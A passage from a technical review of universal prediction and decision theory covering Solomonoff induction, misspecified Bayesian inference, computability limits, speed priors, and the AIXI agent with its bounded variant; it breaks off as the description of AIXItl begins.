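For Markov models, we can give order k the weight 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and these weights sum to 1 over all orders from 0 upwards. If order 2 is enough, a predictor that mixes over all orders loses at most $\log_2 12$, or 3.6 bits, more than order 2 alone. On the sequence 0001 repeated, the mixture loses at most 4.3 bits more than order 3. Its total loss after 1,000 symbols is therefore at most about 39 bits, compared with 522 for order 2. The same approach works for length caps. If the cap L has weight 1/(L(L + 1)), a predictor that mixes over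 all caps loses at most 20 bits more than one that uses a cap of 1,000 bits.

Hutter proves more generally that M's loss exceeds that of any computable mixture ξ by at most about K(ξ) bits, plus a constant, even if the process that generates the data is not computable. For example, a coin may have a bias that no program can compute. Laplace's rule still learns the bias, with an expected regret that typically grows like half of $\log_2 N$, and M does as well up to a constant.

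This is a strong reply to the argument that a correct bound reduces the loss incurred while learning. For the 16 processes, M loses at most about 4 + K(ξ) bits, so the bound can reduce the loss by at most about K(ξ), which is roughly the length of a description of the processes and their weights. But K(ξ) can be hundreds of bits if the processes are complicated, which is a large loss over only a few hundred observations. Mixing also gives up the uniform guarantee, since the limit on the loss now depends on which class turns out to be adequate.

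### Bayesian inference in the wrong class

These guarantees concern the total log loss of the mixture. If the true process is outside the class, the weights may concentrate on a poor model, and the predictions may be bad by another measure. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example of misleading weights. The class contains only two coins, which land on 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and the true coin is fair. Both models are equally bad, but each additional 1 in the lead of 1s over 0s multiplies the odds for the second coin by four. A lead of 100 is not unusual in 10,000 flips, and it gives odds of $2^{200}$ to 1 for one of the two wrong models.

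In a larger class, the weights can shift away from a better model. Grünwald and Langford prove this for a method of turning classifiers into probability models. Each classifier predicts a label of 0 or 1, and the method assumes that it is wrong with the same probability on every example. A classifier therefore keeps some weight after a mistake, which solves the problem of the coin flips.

Suppose that in their construction one good classifier is wrong on 20 percent of examples, and infinitely many bad ones are always right on easy examples and guess on hard ones. If 70 percent of the examples are hard, each bad classifier has an error rate of 35 percent. After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, roughly one bad classifier in $2^{7000}$ has guessed right every time. The prior weights in the proof fall slowly along the list of classifiers, so the first of these has a weight of about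 $2^{-7000}$.

The good classifier starts with a large weight but has made about 2,000 mistakes. Even with the best error rate, it gives the labels a probability of about $2^{-7219}$, since a 20 percent error rate costs 0.722 bits per example. Leaving out smaller terms, the lucky classifier's weight is now larger by a factor of about $2^{219}$, although it has learned nothing about hard examples and will be wrong on 35 percent of new ones. More data will reduce its weight, but by then another lucky classifier further down the list will have the largest weight.

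Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate can stay above that of the best classifier however much data arrives. This affects the single most probable classifier, the full Bayesian mixture, and a common version of the minimum description length method, which picks the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels. By choosing the proportions in their example suitably, they can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to 36 percent when the best classifier's is 20 percent.

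The regret bound limits how often the Bayesian mixture can be wrong. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss, and its total log loss can exceed that of the best classifier only slightly. If the best classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time, its log loss is 0.286 bits per example, so in the long run the mixture's average error rate is at most about 28.6 percent.

A cap would prevent this failure. If there were only $2^{500}$ classifiers, probably none would guess right on several thousand hard examples. Grünwald and Langford say that Bayesian inference recovers whenever the class is finite, or is limited enough that all its classifiers' observed error rates approach their true rates together.

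But an unbounded class can also work if the learner uses a different rule. They show that a learner approaches the best possible error rate if it minimises the observed error rate plus a penalty like the one in the bound above, with ln m in place of ln(1/δ). After 10,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49. The good one scores about 0.22 if its prior weight is 1/2, so the learner picks it.

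One objection is that Bayesian inference was not designed for model classes that exclude the truth. Grünwald and Langford reply that people constantly use it that way in classification, because they rarely know how the noise arises. They admit that their method of converting classifiers into probability models is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs than for those that output only 0 or 1. For decision trees, people usually allow a separate error rate in each leaf, which avoids the problem but requires a much larger class.

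Their result does not show that M fails in the same way. Their class has infinitely many classifiers but is too narrow, because it allows only one kind of noise. The universal class includes every computable kind of noise, so Solomonoff's bound applies if a computable process produces the labels.

Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in linear regression, a much more common method, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Their models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. But in their simulated data, half the points are noisy, and the other half have all inputs and the output equal to exactly zero. The best model uses four inputs, but the class includes models with up to 50 or 100.

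In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, Bayesian inference gave most of the weight to models with far too many inputs. With up to 50 inputs available, the expected squared error was about three times the best possible until about 100 data points had arrived. The predictor eventually recovered, but it needed much more data when the class went up to 100 inputs. When the noise level was constant, as the models assumed, the extra models made almost no difference. The experiments suggest that the predictor would never recover if there were no limit on the number of inputs, though Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this.

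The cumulative log loss remained good throughout. According to the theory, after n points it exceeds that of the best model by only about $3\log_2 n$ bits (roughly 20 bits for 100 points), plus a constant. For any single model in the class, a log loss close to the best implies a squared error close to the best, but this is not true of a mixture. A mixture of several poor models can describe the uneven noise better than any one model does, while its average prediction of the number itself is worse.

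Even with a finite set of model families, more data does not solve the problem quickly. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) cites the regression results as evidence that inference may select arbitrarily bad families at fairly large sample sizes before it finds the best one. In such cases, capping complexity therefore ensures that inference eventually recovers, but not that it predicts well at the sample sizes people actually have.

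Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the weights respond more slowly to the data. They raise the probability each model gives the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses η = 1, and with η = 0 the weights never change. Their method, SafeBayes, picks the η that would have given the lowest expected log loss if the predictor had drawn one model at random according to the current weights at each step, instead of averaging over all of them. This criterion penalises spreading weight over models whose predictions differ.

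In one experiment the method chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the noise assumption was correct, the method usually did only slightly worse than ordinary inference. Choosing η by the mixture's log loss did not work, because the mixture already does well by that measure. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and do not settle how often real data cause the same problem.

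## Can a predictor that considers all models be computed or approximated?

A mixture over all computable models includes the process that generates the data, as long as that process is computable, but no computer can run such a mixture. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

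### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts no better than a fair coin would. A program can build this sequence one bit at a time by computing the probability the predictor gives to a 1, given the bits so far. If this probability is at least 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per step, while a fair coin's is exactly one bit.

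The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule first gives a 1 probability 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 2/5, so the next two bits are 0 and 1, and the pattern 01 repeats forever. A Markov model of order 1 soon predicts this sequence almost perfectly, but it has its own diagonal sequence, as does every other computable predictor.

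The mixture over all computable measures meets Putnam's first condition, because dominance ensures that it learns every computable sequence. It must therefore violate the second, and Solomonoff noted in 1964 that it is not computable. Computing it would require a list of the programs that compute a measure, each of which must return an answer for every string. No algorithm can produce that list, because otherwise the mixture would be computable, and Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence that it fails to learn.

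### Why the larger class is not enough

Solomonoff and Levin got around this obstacle by admitting models that may stop producing output. Sterkenburg explains the idea with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all computable functions that are defined everywhere, as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ Then $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would be computable and defined everywhere, but it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if functions may be undefined for some inputs, because $f_i(i)$ may then have no value. A program can list all of these partial functions, since every Turing machine computes one.

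A program can also list all monotone machines, including those that stop producing output, and each machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M is a mixture of all these semimeasures and is itself one of them.

However, a predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise as the computer runs more programs, so their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.5. A new program for x0 with weight 0.01 lowers it to 0.4, and a later program for x1 with weight 0.03 raises it to 0.625.

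Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable. These predictions are only limit computable, which means a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how close an estimate is or whether the next one will be closer.

Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose we could approximate the probability of a 1 from below. We try longer and longer runs of 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rises above 1/2. This eventually happens because "all 1s" is a computable sequence and the predictor learns it. Since the estimate can only rise, the true probability is also above 1/2. We then add a 0 and start a new run of 1s. The resulting sequence is computable but contains infinitely many 0s, and the predictor loses more than one bit on each, so its total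 loss is infinite. This contradicts dominance, which allows only a finite loss on a computable sequence. The construction does not work against a predictor that is only limit computable, because an estimate above 1/2 may fall again.

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of prediction should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that is not. M's predictions are limit computable, with or without Solomonoff's rescaling. A seemingly more natural version of M leaves out the programs that print only finitely many bits. For some universal machines, this version is not limit computable, because computing it would require knowing which programs will print forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, an agent that chooses actions with a similar mixture, is also not limit computable by default.

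Sterkenburg argues that limit computability falls well short of providing a usable method. Anyone who makes a prediction has to stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the calculation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule determines this, nobody can carry out the method.

### Why a cap on length is not enough

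The length-bounded class is finite, but a computer running every program in it would have to know how long to wait for each one. If it waits for the next bit from every program, it may wait forever. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, print a 0 for each number that is the sum of two primes, and stop printing at the first that is not. According to Goldbach's conjecture, every such number is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program prints forever. Deciding which programs will print again is a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

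Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that, for any cap of L bits on program length, a single number would be enough to build a predictor that eventually stops making errors on any sequence that has a program within the cap. This number, h, is how many programs within the cap print infinite sequences. After observing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs within the cap side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit using one that agrees with the observed bits. When k is small, some of these h programs may later stop printing, but once k is large enough, only those that print forever remain, and the predictor makes no more errors.

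Writing down h takes about $L + 1 + 2\log_2(L+1)$ bits, or 1,021 bits for a cap of 1,000. So a computable predictor exists for each cap, but no general method can find it.

Legg also proves that a much simpler predictor would not work. Suppose a computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on every sequence that a program of at most L bits can generate. A program that runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction needs only a constant c bits more than the predictor. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, so no program of L bits or fewer can generate that sequence. The predictor's shortest program must therefore be longer than L − c bits.

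Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 makes finitely many errors on a million random bits followed by endless 0s. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence of moderate complexity.

For large L, it is also impossible to prove that a particular predictor has this ability. If a formal system contained such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. This program would need only a constant number of bits plus roughly $\log_2 L$ bits to specify L, so the predictor would be far simpler than the theorem allows. Legg estimates that reasonable formal systems reach this limit when L is around 1,000.

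These results put no limit on the time it takes to generate a sequence, and the difficulty comes from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence that has a program writing its nth bit within $2^n$ steps for all large n. After seeing n bits of the sequence, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data to predict the next bit. This is consistent with the theorem because the predictor needs more than $2^n$ steps per prediction, so its diagonal sequence is too slow to belong to the class.

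The theorem is therefore a much weaker obstacle for data that come from reasonably fast processes. But a predictor that takes exponential time has little practical use, so the next question is how fast a predictor that takes running time into account can be.

### Levin search and the speed priors

Levin found a way to search through programs without knowing in advance which one will succeed or how long it will take. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the search as a series of phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program p of at most i bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of p in bits. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least $\ell(p) + \log_2 t$. Levin's complexity Kt of a string is the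 smallest value of this sum among the programs that output the string.

According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, this search is as fast as the fastest program $p$ for $x$, up to a constant factor. But that constant is roughly $2^{\ell(p)}$. If a 30-bit program finds the answer in a million steps, the search finds it in phase 50. If the programs form a prefix-free set, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps, so all 50 phases together take up to about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, the search takes up to about 26 days, while the program alone takes a millisecond.

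Schmidhuber used the same search to define a prior. He started from the postulate, quoted in *The New AI*, that the combined probability of all strings that no program can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. His speed prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that produce x in phase i. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this equals the sum on the left below, and they propose the variant on the right:

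$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)} \qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps p takes to write x. The variant is the Solomonoff prior with each program's weight divided by its running time. It satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate for two reasons. If a string takes more than t steps to compute, each of its programs has its weight divided by more than t, and the original weights add up to at most 1.

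Suppose a 100-bit program writes the first N bits of a sequence within $N^2$ steps. M loses at most 100 bits on this sequence, however long it gets. The variant assigns the data a probability of at least $2^{-100}/N^2$, so it loses at most $100 + 2\log_2 N$ bits, or about 140 bits after a million observations. Schmidhuber's prior loses at most about 240 bits, plus a constant, on the same million observations, because the program's length enters its formula twice.

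For probabilistic processes, Filan and colleagues prove a bound on the variant's expected loss. It applies to every process μ whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. If each prediction costs between 0 and 1, and $L_\mu$ is the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, then the variant's expected extra loss is at most

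$$2D_N + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_N}, \qquad D_N = O(\log N)$$

On a deterministic sequence, $L_\mu$ is 0, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. On noisy data, the extra loss can grow like $\sqrt{N\log N}$, but the average extra loss per prediction still tends to zero.

They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior. If the data are N coin flips, the program that copies them must contain all N bits, and the prior penalizes each bit twice, as the low-temperature version of the Solomonoff prior does. Their method then gives a bound that grows in proportion to N, which guarantees nothing. They suspect no better bound holds, but leave the question open.

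| Prior | Proven to predict well | Time for an arbitrary string | Time if a polynomial-time program generates the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | all computable processes | not computable | not computable |
| $S_{Kt}$ | processes with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | at most exponential | polynomial |

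The times are for approximations to any chosen relative accuracy. The large difference between the two speed priors comes from long programs. After $k$ phases of the search, the missing part of Schmidhuber's prior is at most $2^{-k}$. For the variant, it can be as large as $2/(k + 1)$, because there are so many programs slightly longer than $k$ bits. A random string of $N$ bits may have a probability of only about $2^{-N}$, so Schmidhuber's prior needs around $2N$ phases and the variant around $2^N$. Ignoring smaller factors, 20 random bits would take about $2^{40}$ steps with Schmidhuber's prior. The number of steps for the variant would have more than 300,000 digits.

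Putnam's argument also shows that no approximation of this kind runs in polynomial time on all strings. If one did, its diagonal sequence would be computable in polynomial time, and the predictor would learn it with only a logarithmic number of errors. But the predictor is wrong about it at every step. Filan and colleagues point out that M and the speed priors each predict a certain class of sequences well and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves.

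A fixed cap on the models' description length and running time can avoid these long computations. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor that learns all models within such limits, which the user sets in advance. It offers no guarantee for a model whose running time grows as a higher power of N than the chosen limit allows. The speed priors don't require the user to choose limits, but they take far longer to compute.

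### Convergence or computability

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that two defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. If critics object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders can reply that the Solomonoff priors of different machines almost surely converge to the same predictions. If critics object that M is not computable, defenders can point to computable approximations, which they hope keep most of M's advantages. But these approximations need not converge to the same predictions, so defenders cannot give both replies.

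Every computable probability measure gives its own diagonal sequence probability zero, although another measure may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, the diagonal sequence of the uniform measure is all 0s. After ten 0s, a mixture with half its weight on "always 0" and half on a fair coin gives another 0 a probability of 0.9995, while the uniform measure gives it 1/2 no matter how many 0s have come before.

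The disagreement about the whole future also gets worse with more data. The mixture comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the 0s never ending, while the uniform measure assigns this outcome probability zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that this risk is general. If one prior assigns positive probability to an event that another assigns probability zero, the first also assigns positive probability to the possibility that the same evidence will drive the two towards maximal disagreement.

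Approximations would converge if we accepted only those that rule out the same events, but they would then share an assumption about which computable sequences cannot occur, and the theory was supposed to assume only computability.

Neth also considers the reply that a person's real probabilities are those of M, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. He grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior.

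The results on speed priors suggest that a limited form of convergence is still possible. The bound for $S_{Kt}$ holds for any universal machine that simulates other machines with only polynomial slowdown. It implies that the average squared error tends to zero in expectation, so two such predictors based on different machines come to agree on average. But the data must come from a process whose probabilities can be estimated efficiently. This assumption is stronger than computability, as expected from Neth's argument, but much weaker than the assumptions in most statistical models.

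### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that every computable predictor approximates some Solomonoff prior. For any such predictor, one can choose a universal machine on which it is the only model within the chosen bounds. An example is the machine that needs a 1,000-bit password before it runs other programs. If programs are capped at 900 bits, none contains the whole password, so nearly all of them just copy their input. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and so never learns from data, is then a bounded approximation of that machine's prior.

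Solomonoff defended M as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for prediction. Sterkenburg compares this with the view in epistemology that norms of rationality can guide people who cannot fully satisfy them. On a fixed machine, larger bounds also bring a predictor closer to M in a clear sense, because the bounded definition approaches the original one as the bounds grow.

A bounded mixture also has its own regret bound, and without rescaling, raising the limits on length and time cannot increase its total log loss. This is a reason to prefer higher limits on a given machine, but it does not depend on M.

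Sterkenburg objects that the gold standard gives too little guidance. The theory justifies all Solomonoff priors equally, so it provides no basis for choosing which one to approximate or for judging which approximation will do better on limited data. These priors stand out only because they learn every computable process, and no computable approximation does that. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a given method makes and which data suit them.

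### Neural networks as approximations

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) tried to build an approximation by training neural networks to predict data with a broad range of patterns, which they generated with universal Turing machines. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. The method works in principle because a network minimises its expected log loss by predicting with the true probabilities of its training distribution. If random programs produce the data, those probabilities are the predictions of a mixture over programs.

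Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data can train networks to learn universal prediction strategies. They also note that ordinary training methods can prevent networks from using all the computing power they have in theory. Because the approximation limits running time, even a perfectly trained network would match a resource-bounded mixture and, like any other computable predictor, have a diagonal sequence. But the experimenters choose the machine and the limits before training, so one can test how closely the network matches its target. This makes the claim of approximation much more informative than in Sterkenburg's example, although the choice of machine still needs justification. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses the robustness of such learned predictors.

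Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a stronger claim about language models that were not trained for this purpose. They argue that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. In their argument, arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress a text x into a code, which is shorter the higher the probability the model assigns to x. A program that contains the model, this code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed can reproduce x and then generate a continuation.

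Wan and Mei add up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the programs for x obtained from all seeds. These are only some of the programs for x, so the sum is at most M(x). The sum rises as training shortens the code. They then derive that the ratio of two such sums is proportional to the model's probability for the next token, the unit of text it predicts.

The programs are short because the model's parameters are built into the universal machine, so they no longer count towards program length. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. On an ordinary machine, which does not contain the model, the programs would be longer by about that amount, and their weights smaller by a factor of about $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. This construction chooses the machine to fit the predictor, which is the step Sterkenburg warns about in his objection.

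Arithmetic coding accepts any computable predictor, so the same derivation would show that even a predictor that has learned nothing and always gives every token the same probability approximates Solomonoff induction. A lower training loss brings the sum closer to M(x) for the texts in question, but Wan and Mei do not show how much of M(x) is still missing. The ratio of two sums could therefore be far from M(x1)/M(x), even if each sum is a valid lower bound.

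Wan and Mei also tested a practical suggestion, which was to choose prompt examples for which the language model had little confidence in the correct answer. This improved performance on text classification tasks such as spam detection, and smaller models benefited most. The finding may be useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since one could expect a model to gain more from difficult examples without assuming that it approximates M.

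## How do bounded and unbounded model classes compare in decision making?

Unlike a predictor's forecasts, a decision maker's actions affect the data, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a mistake. Hutter extended universal prediction to this case with AIXI, an agent that maximises its expected reward under a mixture over all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but later results have weakened this claim considerably.

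### How AIXI chooses an action

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment replies with a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. If the agent's lifetime is m cycles, AIXI's next action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\;q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

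The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that outputs the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Programs that contradict the history before cycle k are excluded. The bracket holds the total reward for the remaining cycles. The sums over percepts take an average because the agent does not control them, while each maximum picks the best action, since the agent can choose it after seeing the earlier percepts. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

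Suppose two programs fit the history so far, and in both of them a left button pays 0.5 per press. In a 10-bit program a right button never pays, and in a 12-bit program it always pays 1. The weights are 4 to 1, so the 12-bit program has probability 1/5. With one cycle left, pressing left is worth 0.5 and pressing right is worth 0.2. With m cycles left, the agent can press right once and go back to the left button if nothing comes out. This plan is worth

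$$\tfrac15\,m+\tfrac45\cdot 0.5\,(m-1)=0.6m-0.4$$

compared with 0.5m for always pressing left. Trying the right button is therefore better with five or more cycles left. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, since the formula already includes the value of what the agent may learn.

### Why good predictions do not guarantee good decisions

Suppose instead that under the 10-bit program, pressing right stops both buttons from ever giving reward again. Trying the right button is then worth 0.2m, which is less than the 0.5m from always pressing left, whatever the lifetime m. The agent therefore always presses left. Both programs predict the same result for pressing left, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. If the 12-bit program is true, the agent correctly predicts the result of everything it does but gets only half the reward it could have had.

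Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe how AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but, in general, not the rewards of actions it never takes. A small prediction regret therefore does not limit how much reward the agent loses.

For some model classes, no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all the rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever, and in the other the actions are swapped. Every deterministic policy gets no reward in one of the two. By contrast, a predictor that gave the two environments equal weight would lose at most one bit.

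An agent can make far more errors than a predictor, even if every mistake is reversible. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit code. A predictor that sees each bit after guessing it makes at most 20 errors. An agent that learns only whether its whole guess was right may fail 1,048,575 times before it opens the lock. Hutter concludes from a similar example that an error bound for agents that depends only on the environment's complexity K(μ) cannot be much better than $2^{K(\mu)}$.

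These examples involve two environments, or about a million, so a cap on program length does not remove the difficulty.

### What a bad choice of machine does to AIXI

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. A program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment.

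The argument works only if the class contains these specially built environments. In a class with a single environment, only the best policies are Pareto optimal, so restricting the class can make the criterion informative.

AIXI also has the highest average reward across environments, weighted by its own prior. This is true by construction, and it depends heavily on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any computable policy π one likes, such as doing nothing, unless that policy's prospects are very poor. They take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

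$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Rewards are scaled so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.01. As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so ν keeps about 99 percent of the weight. A deviation can earn reward only under ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If the value of π is above 0.01, AIXI never deviates from it and so never finds out that ν is wrong.

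The same prior hardly affects prediction. While the agent follows π, ξ′ assigns the data slightly more than half the probability that ξ does, so its total loss is less than one bit higher. Requiring short interpreters between machines would not exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, the new machine can run the old one with only 7 extra bits. An interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the old machine and π, which takes few bits if both are simple. Leike and Hutter add that such a requirement would only move the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

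If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI with this prior earns a third of the possible reward, less than it would earn by guessing at random. But an agent that maximizes only the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because later outcomes don't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. With two actions and a lifetime of m cycles, the machine reads m random bits and uses one in each cycle to decide whether to swap the agent's action for the other one. The environment then receives random actions whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value. This machine is unnatural because none of its programs has m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

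Any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions can have a dogmatic prior if we can choose the weights freely. The second version of the button example is such a case, with just two programs.

### What restricted classes make possible

A policy is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment in the class, its average reward approaches the best possible average as its lifetime grows. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, because it contains pairs of environments in which the first action determines all later reward. For narrower classes, Hutter reports from his earlier work that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayesian mixture agent for that class is too.

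His examples include prediction and classification tasks, repeated games, and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. They also include ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state. Some of these classes are infinite, while a class of only two environments with a trap has no self-optimising policy. The difference depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, and a cap on program length does not ensure that it can.

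The agent must also look far enough ahead. In the first version of the button example, an agent that always plans three cycles ahead values trying the right button at 1.4 and pressing left at 1.5, so it never tries the right button. For the same reason, an agent that discounts future rewards at a fixed rate can stay with a poor slot machine forever.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012) change the decision rule in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* and get a guarantee for any finite class of deterministic environments, with or without traps. Their agent considers the environments that fit the history and picks the one in which it could earn the most reward. It follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment, then removes every contradicted environment and picks again.

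Because the class is finite, contradictions can occur only finitely often. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards it expected. The true environment was always among the candidates, so these rewards are at least as high as the best the agent could earn in that environment. The agent is therefore acting optimally, even if it assumes the wrong environment.

Sunehag and Hutter also limit how long this takes. Suppose a reward counts γ times as much for each cycle of delay. The number of cycles in which the agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the best one is at most

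$$|\mathcal M|\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of environments. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, this is about 46 cycles per environment. A class of all programs of at most 20 bits could contain about 2.1 million environments, which gives a bound of 97 million cycles. Each additional bit in the cap doubles the bound, whereas it adds only about one bit to a predictor's regret bound.

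The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, which may already be a trap. In the second version of the button example, the optimistic agent presses right because the 12-bit program offers the higher reward. If the 10-bit program is true, both buttons then stop giving any reward. The agent now counts as optimal because no policy could get any reward from there, even though the Bayesian agent would have kept receiving 0.5 per cycle.

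When an environment involves chance, a percept may make a hypothesis unlikely without ruling it out. Sunehag and Hutter's agent therefore drops an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below z times the highest probability assigned by any environment. With probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal M|-1)$, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of environments, the agent eventually comes within any chosen ε of the optimum. With a thousand environments, a 99 percent guarantee requires z to be at most about 0.00001.

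The method also works for infinite classes that are compact, but the argument does not extend to the class of all programs. For any history, some program fits it and gives the maximum reward if the agent next does something new, so the optimistic agent could keep testing such programs forever.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that for any reasonable way of discounting, no agent eventually acts optimally in all deterministic computable environments. For some ways of discounting, including a fixed rate per cycle, an agent can act optimally on average over time in all of them, but no computable agent can. AIXI fails to meet even this weaker standard, as Laurent Orseau had shown, because it does not explore enough. To meet it, Lattimore and Hutter added an exploration component to an agent similar to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)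 recommends Thompson sampling for the same purpose. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and follows the best policy for that environment for a while.

Leike and Hutter doubt that optimality on average is a good goal. An agent can achieve it by entering a trap where the best policy is easy to find but yields almost no reward. It also requires exploratory actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

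### AIXItl

AIXI is not computable, so Hutter designed a version with limits on time and program length. He first considered applying these limits to the environment programs in the mixture. The resulting agent is computable, but it still has to work through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. Hutter proves only that it is better than other agents that plan by brute force, and he points out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

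AIXItl limits the class of policies rather than the class of environments. It considers only policy programs of length at most L (the l in its name) that use at most t computing steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. AIXItl measures that reward under the mixture over all environments, so its class of environments is unbounded.

It works as follows:

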